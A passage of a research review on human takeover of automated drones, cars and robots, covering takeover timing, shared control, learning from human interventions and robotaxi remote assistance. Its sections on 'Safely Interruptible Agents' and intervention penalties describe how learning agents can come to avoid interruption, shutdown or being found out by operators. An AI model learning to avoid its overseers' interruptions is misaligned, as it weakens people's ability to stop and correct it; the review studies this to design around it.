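That test used five-minute simulated videos, each showing 250 parked vehicles. Ten were targets, recognisable by an open tailgate. Eighteen people found 97.5% of the targets in one video, 96% in two and 91% in four. Their workload ratings changed much more, rising from 11 to 23 to 56 on a 100-point scale. Software that drew corners around likely targets made no difference to either measure. It marked either 60% or 90% of the real targets, but participants were already finding nearly all of them, and they still had to scan every video to see the marks.

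In another experiment, picture size did not affect how many targets the 16 participants found, but they averaged 3.25 false alarms with four small pictures and 1.87 with four large ones. The time a target stayed on the screen mattered far more than its apparent size. Carretta and colleagues cite a model by Wilson and colleagues in which the chance of finding a target is close to zero when it is on the screen for less than 0.8 seconds, rises steeply until about 3 seconds and then levels off.

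This gives a reason to take over a camera briefly. If the small search drone with a 30-metre-wide view sees about 22 metres of ground along its line of flight, then at 12 metres per second a spot stays in the picture for less than two seconds. At that duration, the chance of noticing something still rises steeply with viewing time. Holding the camera on a doubtful spot for one more second means missing only 360 square metres of new ground. Beyond three seconds or so, more viewing time adds little to the chance of noticing something, though identifying it may take longer.

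### Six pairs and a shared pool of drones

In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) let participants move the cameras themselves. In this NASA study, six pairs of men aged 19 to 25 shared three or five simulated drones. One member of each pair watched a building in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, follow military ones and attack any that became armed. Before attacking, they had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera. They also answered chat messages. All the participants played video games for at least ten hours a week, but none had flown a drone.

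Each pair controlled the drones in three ways. With manual control, they set every flight path and pointed every camera by hand. With sensor aids, they could see where each drone's camera was pointed, keep the same area in view as a drone moved, or link cameras to point at one spot. With "plays", they gave a short command, such as to watch a building or follow a road, and the software handled both the flying and the camera.

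| Measure | Manual control | Sensor aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Fern and colleagues conclude that plays worked best. Plays did halve the time to attack in the city, and the overall score does not include time. But the overall scores for plays and manual control did not differ significantly, and manual operators answered more messages. Six pairs are also too few to rule out a modest difference either way. The results support plays for tasks the designer has foreseen, since the three plays in the experiment matched the participants' jobs almost exactly. They provide little evidence about searches in which the next step depends on what has just appeared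 in the video.

Participants performed worst with the sensor aids, even though they rated them as useful as plays, with both averaging 6.75 out of 7. They had little practice and may have spent time working out which aid to use. A designer who relied only on these ratings would have wrongly concluded that the sensor aids worked as well as plays.

Linking cameras also spreads the effect of a takeover. If an operator moves one of two linked cameras away from the search, both drones stop covering their strips. In the 30-second example, the gap doubles to 12 hectares.

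Having more drones helped these participants, who marked 68% of civilian vehicles with five drones and 55% with three. This is compatible with the Air Force results, because each extra video there added more targets to find, while the NASA pairs used their extra cameras on the same building and road.

### The moment of transfer

These experiments measured how well people used a camera over minutes, but revealed much less about the seconds when they took control. At TNO, every trial began with a takeover. The automation aimed the camera at the truck for 10 seconds, then the participant had to follow it manually. Korteling and van der Borg excluded the first 20 seconds of each trial from their analysis, so the published errors leave out the 10 seconds after the takeover. This was reasonable for a study of steady tracking, but it excluded data on 384 takeovers, 24 from each of the 16 participants.

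In the NASA study, an operator who wanted a partner's drone had to request it, and control passed instantly once the partner approved. The results do not include how long requests waited or how often partners refused. The delay could matter a good deal, because a partner busy inspecting a vehicle might not notice the request, just as the student pilots were slow to deal with gauges. An override like the one in the NATO draft would avoid the wait, but the partner might lose a camera in the middle of an attack.

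Wickens and Dixon came closest to testing a handback. When participants finished an inspection, they pressed the button again, and the camera zoomed back out. With automated navigation, the drone then returned to its route, but without it, participants had to find their destination again and steer towards it. They asked to see their instructions again more often on these missions, particularly in the middle of a leg. This suggests that automation made it easier to resume the flight, but the count is only a rough measure because the instructions also covered what to report.

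A direct test could use much the same equipment. Halfway through a search, an object would appear at the edge of the picture, and the participant would take over the camera to identify it. Researchers could record how long the participant took to centre the object, how far the picture jumped at the handback and how much ground the drone missed. They could also ask the participant to mark the missed area on a map. Comparing an immediate handback with a smooth one would show whether bumpless transfer makes a practical difference to a search. The TNO study recorded the tracking error only once a second, which would be too slow to catch a jump lasting a few tenths of a second.

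## Experiments with people who take over a vehicle

Researchers know much more about the seconds after a driver takes over a car than about those after an operator takes over a camera. They have timed three things: how soon the driver touches the controls, how long the driver needs to decide what to do, and how long it takes until control is steady. The first can take two or three seconds and the last more than half a minute, so a "takeover time" means little unless the reader knows which of the three was measured.

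### How soon drivers touch the controls

Most experiments start timing at a takeover request, which is a sound, light or vibration that signals the driver to take control. If the car gives no warning, timing starts when the hazard appears. Timing stops when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Steering commonly counts once the wheel has turned 2 degrees, and braking once the pedal has moved 10% of its full range.

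*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 such experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Average take-over times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out why the times varied so much, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

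| Difference between the two conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
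| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can react from how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of an emergency. In some experiments, drivers who reacted quickly also braked or steered dangerously hard.

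Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 drivers, travelling at 70 mph without an emergency, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The fastest would have travelled about 60 metres in that time and the slowest about 800. Some of the slow drivers could probably have reacted much sooner, so the longest time is a poor estimate of how long drivers need in an emergency. It is more useful for deciding how early a car should announce a motorway exit.

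Averages can also hide the most dangerous cases. If nine drivers respond in two seconds and the tenth never responds, leaving out the tenth gives an average of two seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that such omissions make the published averages too low. They found that response times vary more between drivers when the average is higher, but they warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

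They also did not measure how well people drove after taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) credits them with finding that longer warnings improve performance as well as lengthening takeover time, but they were citing an earlier review of eleven studies for the claim about performance. Longer warnings may well improve performance, but the evidence for this comes from far fewer than 129 experiments.

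### How long the steering takes to settle

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured what happened after control passed to the driver. They analysed data from 37 people in a moving simulator on a motorway with gentle bends. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation switched back on.

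Drivers made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after taking over. Over the next 10 to 15 seconds they made many more, and the car's position in its lane varied more. Both measures levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 300 metres in the first 10 seconds and more than a kilometre before the steering settles.

The car wandered least during those first 10 seconds, when the driver was hardly steering. It was probably still following the path the automation had set. A system that scored drivers only on lane position would therefore give them their best scores before they had really taken control.

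Drivers watched the road more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule. They also made more corrections, which Merat and colleagues interpret as better control, though the difference in lane position was not statistically significant. When the automation switched off because a driver had looked away, the driver's gaze kept wandering for up to 40 seconds. By the third switch-off, about half the drivers had learned to watch the road well enough to keep the automation on.

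The drivers' behavior stopped changing after 40 seconds, but it may not have returned to normal by then. The researchers did not compare them with people who had been driving by hand all along. A driver may also be able to avoid an obstacle long before the steering settles, because a single swerve does not require sustained, steady lane keeping.

Steering can also go wrong because the car now responds differently. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this in a real car. According to Kubota (2016) in Stanford News, 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second track course with a straight followed by a lane change. After each run, the car drove itself back to the start.

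After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1. Turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees then turned the front wheels by 15 degrees instead of 2. This imitated the more sensitive steering of a car at higher speed. The drivers knew about the change and could try it on the straight, but they still turned too far or not far enough and had to correct. Ten runs later the researchers restored the original ratio, and the drivers had to adjust again, this time by turning the wheel further. They completed their lane changes throughout. The drivers did not need to adjust in this way when the force needed to turn the wheel changed.

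The experiment made the steering 7.5 times as sensitive. If one ignores tyre slip, the sideways acceleration from a given wheel angle rises with the square of the speed, so driving about 2.7 times as fast would have the same effect, such as at 110 km/h instead of 40. A driver could face this change after handing over control in a town and taking it back on a motorway. However, drivers have years of practice with the effect of speed and none with a 2:1 steering ratio, so the experiment may overstate the difficulty.

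Camera zoom creates the same problem. If a tracking program narrows the view from 40 degrees to 4 while the operator is doing something else, the same push on the joystick shifts the picture ten times as far across the screen. Slowing the gimbal in proportion to the zoom, which MAVLink's gimbal manager can do, would let the operator keep using familiar movements.

### Whether the settling times fit the mathematics

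Kaustubh and colleagues used a fixed model of the driver to calculate dwell time, and in one design the minimum manual period was 8.76 seconds. Merat's drivers had barely begun to correct the steering by then. They next steered a great deal, and only later settled into a pattern that a fixed set of equations might describe. The assumption of a fixed driver model is therefore weakest in the first seconds after a takeover, when the calculation would allow another switch.

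Each driver in Merat's experiment had a full minute in control, and the steering leveled off, so the result does not show that the car would become unstable. To test the dwell time, researchers would have to switch control back and forth at different rates and see at which rates the steering swings stopped dying away.

The track experiment suggests that real drivers are more adaptable than the model. After the change in ratio, the same wheel movements would have had 7.5 times the usual effect on the car. Kaustubh and colleagues' simulated driver strayed too far from its path at 90 km/h if its gain was above 2. The real drivers wobbled but still changed lanes, so they must have reduced their movements considerably, though not by exactly the right amount. The comparison is rough because the two tests differed in speed and task.

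The Mitsubishi handback test avoids some of this uncertainty, but it does not show when the same driver will be ready to take over again.

### Switching the automation off or keeping its help

If drivers need time to settle, the automation could help them as they do so instead of switching off at once. In *Highly Automated Driving* (2019), van Dintel compared the two approaches in a moving simulator at Delft. The automation drove at 100 km/h while participants played a game on a touch screen. Every 90 to 120 seconds a stationary car appeared ahead, and the participant had 5 or 7 seconds to avoid it by changing lanes.

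In the traded version, the automation switched off as soon as the participant braked or pushed the wheel firmly. In the shared version, it stayed on at reduced strength and guided the wheel through a four-second lane change. Thirty people made ten takeovers with each version, or 600 in all.

Sharing control made little difference to how soon drivers acted, which was about 2 seconds after a 5-second warning and 2.6 seconds after a 7-second one. But drivers who shared control then steered clear of a collision earlier and swerved less sharply. They also kept closer to their own average path, though this was partly because the guidance pulled every lane change towards the same curve.

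But they passed closer to the stationary car. With a 5-second warning and a 2-second reaction time, drivers had only 3 seconds left for a lane change that the software had planned to last 4 seconds. A driver who wanted to move over faster had to push against the motor, and van Dintel measured more of this conflict after the shorter warning. He suggests guidance that speeds up in urgent situations.

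Drivers had four collisions with traded control and one with shared control, which is weak evidence that sharing was safer. If both versions were equally risky, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. A timing error also gave drivers only 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the traded takeovers, so that version had more urgent cases. For the other safety measures, van Dintel replaced each collision with the same driver's average from similar takeovers, which removed the worst outcomes from the comparison.

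The shared version dropped to partial strength in one step and stayed there until the driver switched it off or returned to automatic driving. Van Dintel also cites an experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda in which the help faded steadily once the driver began to steer. Drivers kept a steadier position with the fading help than when the automation switched off at the moment of the request, but they did not do significantly better than when the automation waited for them to steer and then switched off. Much of the benefit may therefore come from waiting until the driver is ready, which a traded system can also do.

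In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement with 32 drivers in a desktop simulator. The driver and the computer each supplied half of the steering and pedal commands. The computer's half imitated a recording of an experienced driver. The car in front braked hard, either one second after the takeover request or, in the urgent case, at the same moment.

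The researchers measured how close each driver came to a crash by the smallest time to collision, which is how long the two cars would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. Sharing control increased this margin on average in both cases. In the urgent case, 26 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds, one lost more than 0.2 seconds, and five changed by less. But with shared control, the time spent close to a collision varied more between drivers, and several drivers crashed. Since only one driver was grouped as doing worse, some of the crashes must not show up in this grouping, perhaps because it averages each driver's runs.

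Giving the computer a fixed half share of control can weaken a driver's correct response. If the driver brakes hard enough to slow the car at 8 metres per second squared but the computer does not brake, the car slows at only half that rate and needs about 15 metres to stop from 40 km/h instead of 8. Drivers also tended to brake later when they shared control, possibly because they expected the computer to help.

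Zhou and colleagues link poor results to mental overload because the one driver who did worse reported a much higher workload, but a single driver cannot establish that link. They also suggest that shared control suits women better, because all ten women benefited. However, 16 of the 22 men also benefited, and if sex made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all six drivers who did not benefit were men.

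### What simulators leave out

A simulator lets researchers present the same emergency to the same person with two designs, in a balanced order. If the results differ consistently, the design is the likely cause. This is hard to establish on the road, where drivers choose when to use automation and each emergency is different.

The measured times are less reliable than the comparisons between conditions. Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in real cars. They expect simulators to show correctly whether a change makes drivers faster or slower, but not necessarily by how many seconds. Drivers who know they cannot be hurt may react less urgently. In van Dintel's simulator, a driver who did not respond passed through the stationary car.

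Frequent emergencies have the opposite effect. Van Dintel's participants had to take over at least every two minutes, and drivers in the combined studies were a second faster on their second takeover. A commuter may use automation for months without needing to take over suddenly, and an hour in a simulator cannot show how closely that person still watches the road.

Road studies can fill this gap, but they have to time takeovers differently. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines ordinary driving with assistance systems that the driver must supervise. Many drivers intervene without any request from the car, so there is no alarm to start timing from. The researchers instead count back from the logged moment when the assistance disengages to the driver's first action.

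The lead recorded in a road log leaves out the time the driver took to notice the problem. Suppose a lorry starts to drift into the lane, the driver brakes three seconds later, and the assistance disengages 0.2 seconds after that. A simulator experiment would record a takeover time of 3 seconds, while the road log would show a lead of 0.2 seconds. The two figures measure different parts of the same event, so a short lead on the road does not mean that drivers react faster there.

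The road study also cites a review by McDonald and colleagues, which concludes that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, evidence of danger builds up in the driver's mind until it is strong enough to trigger a response. That would fit the faster reactions in urgent situations, since a nearby obstacle grows quickly in the driver's view.

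*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* describes another simulator experiment, on why drivers are unprepared to take over. The experiment combines three levels of traffic with three distracting tasks to separate how much drivers know about the situation from how much attention they have to spare. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a display of nearby cars could help a driver who has not seen them but could make things worse for one who already has too much to take in.

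### Deciding from a distance

A remote operator may have to decide whether to take over a vehicle before touching any controls. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied this decision at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden without having participants drive. The 33 participants watched simulated video from an unmanned ground vehicle, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. When the vehicle stopped at a narrow gap and requested help, participants pressed a key to take over or to let it continue, and the scene ended.

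The researchers compared cases in which the ground vehicle's own camera showed a clear path. In half of them, the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or fallen logs in the way. Participants took over in 31.8% of these conflicting cases (42 of 132), compared with 7.6% of the cases where both views agreed (10 of 132). Each participant made four decisions of each kind.

The path was clear each time, so none of these takeovers was necessary. Still, participants trusted the ground vehicle in about two-thirds of the conflicting cases. Taking over was also a reasonable precaution for someone who could not tell which picture was right, and it has little downside when the vehicle has already stopped. The downside would be greater if the operator had to leave another vehicle unattended.

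Participants took 3.6 seconds on average to decide, and conflicting pictures did not make them significantly slower. But timing started at the request, and a still from the drone often appeared a few seconds earlier, so participants could already have been thinking about it. The comparison is also uneven because the still did not appear beforehand in the truck scene without a conflict. People who drove often took about two seconds longer than the others, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested several personal traits.

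Participants rated the reliability of the drone's information at 3.2 out of 7 and the ground vehicle's at 5.7, but only three would have preferred a system without the drone's view. Most valued the advance notice, although several did not know how old the still image was. Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference between the two views. A search drone's operator studying a still of the orange patch would need the same information, because a hiker may have moved since the camera took it.

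Participants felt more responsible when they had decisions to make than when they could only watch, with average ratings of 3.9 and 2.9 out of 7, and they reported no more mental effort. However, each mission lasted only about ten minutes, and pressing a key is much easier than driving the vehicle through the gap.

Some supervisors have to notice a problem without a request to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 11 novices, 11 people with some experience and 5 experts to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Until they intervened, everyone saw the same recorded journey. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

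Novices intervened earlier than experts or people with some experience, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experts gave it more time to recover by itself, then placed waypoints that led it away from the trouble. The robot covered significantly more ground after interventions by experts or people with some experience than it did alone, but not after interventions by novices. In the first tunnel, novices and people with some experience tended to send it into a narrow passage where it would struggle.

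In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It made no serious mistake until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Few participants noticed, and each could intervene only once, so anyone who had stepped in earlier could not correct the mistake. This limit may also have encouraged experts to wait longer than they would in a real mission.

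The differences between groups are less certain than they appear from the published statistics. The test of timing treats all 108 interventions as independent, although each of the 27 participants made four. An impatient person will tend to intervene early in every tunnel, so four early interventions by one person are weaker evidence than one each by four people. There were also only five experts, so a couple of unusual individuals could have shifted the result.

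Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and those with some experience only 4.2. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, novices most strongly. Jiang and colleagues propose that a robot should estimate an operator's expertise from their behaviour and adjust its requests accordingly. Timing alone would not be enough to estimate expertise, because a novice who has misread a pause and an expert who has seen the dead end coming may both intervene early.

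## Experiments with robots that learn from takeovers

The effect of an ordinary override ends at the handback. The search drone's camera returns to its previous pattern, and the operator will have to make the same correction tomorrow. A controller that learns also records what the operator did and uses it as training data. Ten seconds on the joystick can then change how the camera behaves for months, including on hillsides the operator has never seen.

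The robot learns through its policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into an action. Engineers often start by training the policy to copy recorded human demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning. Skilled demonstrators rarely get into difficulty, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A small steering error can take the robot into a situation the recordings don't cover, where its next error is likely to be larger.

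### The learning loop

A method called DAgger collects the missing examples by having an expert supply the right action in situations the robot has got itself into. At each instant, a weighted coin toss decides whether the expert's command or the robot's goes to the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that a driver whose commands only sometimes take effect experiences this as a lag and starts to steer differently. In their version, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2019, the person decides when to switch:

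1. The robot acts under its current policy while a person watches.
2. The person takes over when the robot seems to be entering an unsafe situation. In the test car, they did this by turning the wheel.
3. The person steers back to safety with sole control. The software saves what the robot sensed at each moment together with the person's action.
4. The person hands control back, in this case by pressing a button.
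5. After a batch of drives, the software adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the policy. The loop then starts again.

Kelly and colleagues trained a first policy to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, using 10,000 recorded actions. They then gave each training method five more rounds of about 2,000 actions. Under DAgger, the person's command took effect 85% of the time in the first round and 44% in the fifth. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster, and DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the person had the least control.

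Kelly and colleagues also tested a real car among simulated obstacles, for roughly a kilometre with each method. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger did neither. A kilometre without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to three collisions per kilometre, and the researchers treat this test only as a reason for further trials.

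Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the software measured its "doubt" by how much they disagreed. The threshold was the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the car's collision rate was 12 times higher when it started with doubt above the threshold than below it.

### Two people and twelve robots

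*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system, in which two people supervise twelve robot arms doing laboratory work. A floor operator walks among the robots, rearranges the equipment between attempts and presses a key when a robot needs help. A teleoperator stays in one place and controls the chosen robot through a virtual-reality headset. Software that predicts failures can also call for a takeover.

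Each robot receives its commands in short batches. When the takeover signal arrives, it discards the commands it has not yet carried out, waits until the teleoperator's signal is synchronised, and then follows the teleoperator. If it kept the old commands, it might still be carrying them out after the teleoperator had started to move the arm.

Another program cuts the recordings of the robots' own work into segments. It keeps those that show progress or recovery from an error and discards those in which the robot is idle or causing a failure. A robot that fumbles a test tube three times before inserting it has completed the task, but a policy trained on the whole recording would learn to fumble too. The next training set combines the kept segments, the teleoperator's corrections and the original training data in roughly equal parts.

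| Task | Success before | Success after | Completed per hour before | Completed per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 | 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 13 | 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14 | 37 |
| Prepare a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 | 112 |

The stirrer task had one round of training and the others had two. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per test, so one attempt could change a rate by five points.

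The first round made the robots more successful but slower at three of the tasks. The average time for the refrigerator task rose from 72 to 85 seconds, then fell to 67 after the second round. Zhai and colleagues explain that corrections taught the robots to recover from mistakes they were still making. In the second round, the robots' own recordings contained more clean attempts for them to copy.

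To measure how much human effort the robots' own recordings saved, they trained other policies on the same number of corrections but without those recordings. Adding the recordings made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large. In the first round of the refrigerator task, for example, 201 corrections alone raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 25 points when the recordings were added.

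This comparison shows that the robots' recordings are useful, but not that cutting them up is necessary, because no policy was trained on the uncut recordings. It also counts corrections rather than working hours. Zhai and colleagues did not compare their staffing of two people for twelve robots with any other, so the labour saved by using two people for twelve robots is still unmeasured.

### When robots can learn without more corrections

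*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, combined human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards for its results. The software estimates whether each action brought the robot closer to success than expected, labels the action good or bad accordingly, and trains the policy on both kinds. Each round of training on cardboard box assembly used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could intervene. After two rounds, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour.

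Most of this gain may not have come from the corrections. Amin and colleagues also trained a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts over two rounds without any corrections, and its output rose by 50%. They think corrections are best for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find alone. They don't expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts vary in how well they intervene.

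In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots learn first from demonstrations and HG-DAgger takeovers, then only from the fleet's own successful attempts. With 96 robots packaging phones, the second stage reduced failures from 25 to 2 in 120 trials. People still had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment. Takeovers therefore seem most valuable early in training, before the robots succeed often enough to learn from their own attempts.

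### What takeovers teach by accident

In an experiment with eight people supervising simulated robots, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the supervisors tended to intervene when the robot had stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Amin and colleagues' software nevertheless labels every correction as good, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for robots in shops. By *Q-OIL*'s measure, this rule would teach a robot many actions that are no better than its own.

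The transfer of control can also spoil the data. *ROVE* (2026), which treats corrections to humanoid robots as uneven in quality, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make a robot hand jump and perform worse afterwards. If the software records the jump as part of the correction, the policy may learn to reproduce it. This gives designers another reason to make transfers bumpless.

The search drone's operator might take over the camera whenever something orange appears, and always zoom in before centring it. A policy trained on these takeovers would learn to look for orange and to zoom too early, and might be no better than before at detecting a hiker in a grey coat. Longer takeovers mean fewer interruptions, but they also add more of the operator's habits to the training data.

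HELP's failure predictor learns the floor operator's habits directly. Its examples of a robot needing help are images from the moments when the operator pressed the key, and its examples of normal work come from the robots' own runs. One person watching twelve robots will probably miss some failures. If recordings of those failures count as normal work, the predictor will learn to miss similar ones.

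Some software learns from the fact that a person intervened. RLIF, a method described in *UniIntervene++* (2026), penalizes the robot whenever an intervention begins. The person must judge correctly that something was wrong, but their correction need not be good. However, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a simulated lander can avoid interventions either by landing safely or by never going near the ground. The penalty would be even less suitable for the search camera, because its operator takes over when it has found something interesting, and the policy would learn to avoid finding things.

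Fewer takeovers therefore don't necessarily mean that the robot has improved. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of time under human control over the last five attempts and also tests how often the robot succeeds alone. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that fewer interventions are not an improvement if failures increase. It also recommends recording both the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out, because otherwise a person's rescue can look like the robot's success.

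### Learning as if nobody had intervened

Designers may instead want the robot to learn its task as though nobody would interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out when reinforcement learning does this. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If half its trips earn nothing, the average trip earns 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designer wanted it to go out.

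Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as an action the robot has to take, not as part of its surroundings. Let Q(s, a) be the robot's estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose it takes that action, earns r and reaches state s′. Two standard algorithms then move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any next action a′)
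Sarsa: r + γ × (Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ the robot actually takes)

Here γ sets how much future rewards count. For a single trip with γ = 1, going outside earns nothing by itself. The next action is either carrying a box, worth 1, or a forced shutdown, worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of the two and values going outside at 1, so the interruptions don't affect it. Sarsa averages what happened and values going outside at 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the interruptions bias it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen itself.

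Their proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state, which conflicts with a dependable stop button. If an operator always stopped the robot at a cliff edge, it would never learn what happens there. The proof therefore requires the button to fail sometimes, though less and less often. Under one of their schedules, the button works with probability 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more dependable but gives the robot less experience of whatever the operator interrupts.

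A camera operator might tolerate such a button, but a driver could not. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust the policy directly instead of estimating Q. The result doesn't make HG-DAgger unbiased either, because HG-DAgger is meant to learn from the person's actions.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted recording is likely to introduce a bias too. Suppose a drone flies past a cliff ten times and the operator takes over on the four flights that drift towards it. Deleting those four leaves only the six good flights, so the route looks safe.

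### Whether repeated correction converges

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proved that, after enough rounds of corrections, DAgger produces at least one good policy, provided that the type of policy being trained can imitate the expert closely. The good policy may not be the last one. Ideally each round would produce a better policy than the one before, but the proof does not guarantee this.

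*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the policies converge, and the last one is reliable, if a constant θ is below 1, but that they can get steadily worse if θ is above 1. θ rises when a small change in the policy greatly changes the situations the robot encounters, and falls when the training data favour one policy more sharply.

In their example, the policy is a single number x, and the best value is 0. Running the policy puts the robot in state θx, where the expert's correction is also θx. Retraining sets x to the average of all the corrections so far.

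| θ | First policy | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 55 | 220 |

Each correction is right for the state the robot is in, but retraining on it moves the robot to a different state. Convergence can be slow even when the constant in the bound from *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) is below 1. If the constant is 0.9, halving DAgger's average shortfall can take 32 times as many rounds.

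Cheng and Boots show that keeping enough of the expert's own demonstrations in the training data restores convergence. With θ = 10, the demonstrations need more than nine times the weight of the corrections. Mixing in the original data, as HELP does, may help for the same reason. Amin and colleagues instead limit drift by starting each round of training from the original pre-trained policy rather than the latest one.

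These proofs assume an expert who corrects the robot in every situation it encounters, and always in the same way. In HG-DAgger, a person corrects the robot only when they choose to take over, and may do so differently when tired, so the guarantees do not automatically apply. The experiments with HELP and at Physical Intelligence ran for at most two rounds of retraining, too few to show convergence. The box-assembling robot's output fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

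## Records from robotaxis and driver-assistance systems in use

Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and every company that runs them employs remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. Waymo, the largest operator, uses remote assistance, in which staff advise the car while it continues to drive itself. Tesla's staff also give advice, but the company allows them to drive the car remotely as well.

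Much of the public information about these arrangements comes from a political dispute. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles to ask how their remote staff worked. The next day he questioned industry officials at a hearing, where Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote assistants are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies answered his letter in writing, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Their replies are good evidence of how each company intends its system to work, but weaker evidence of its actual performance. Only Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance, which the certification company TÜV SÜD carried out in 2025.

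### Advising a car that keeps driving

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to an available agent with the right certification. Tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice or wait before acting on it. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool.

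Agents do not watch the cars between requests. Having the car request help should remove most of the delay before an operator notices a problem, which Cummings and Mitchell found to be a serious problem in drone supervision. But this works only when the car detects its own uncertainty. If it misinterprets a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and no agent is watching to notice the error.

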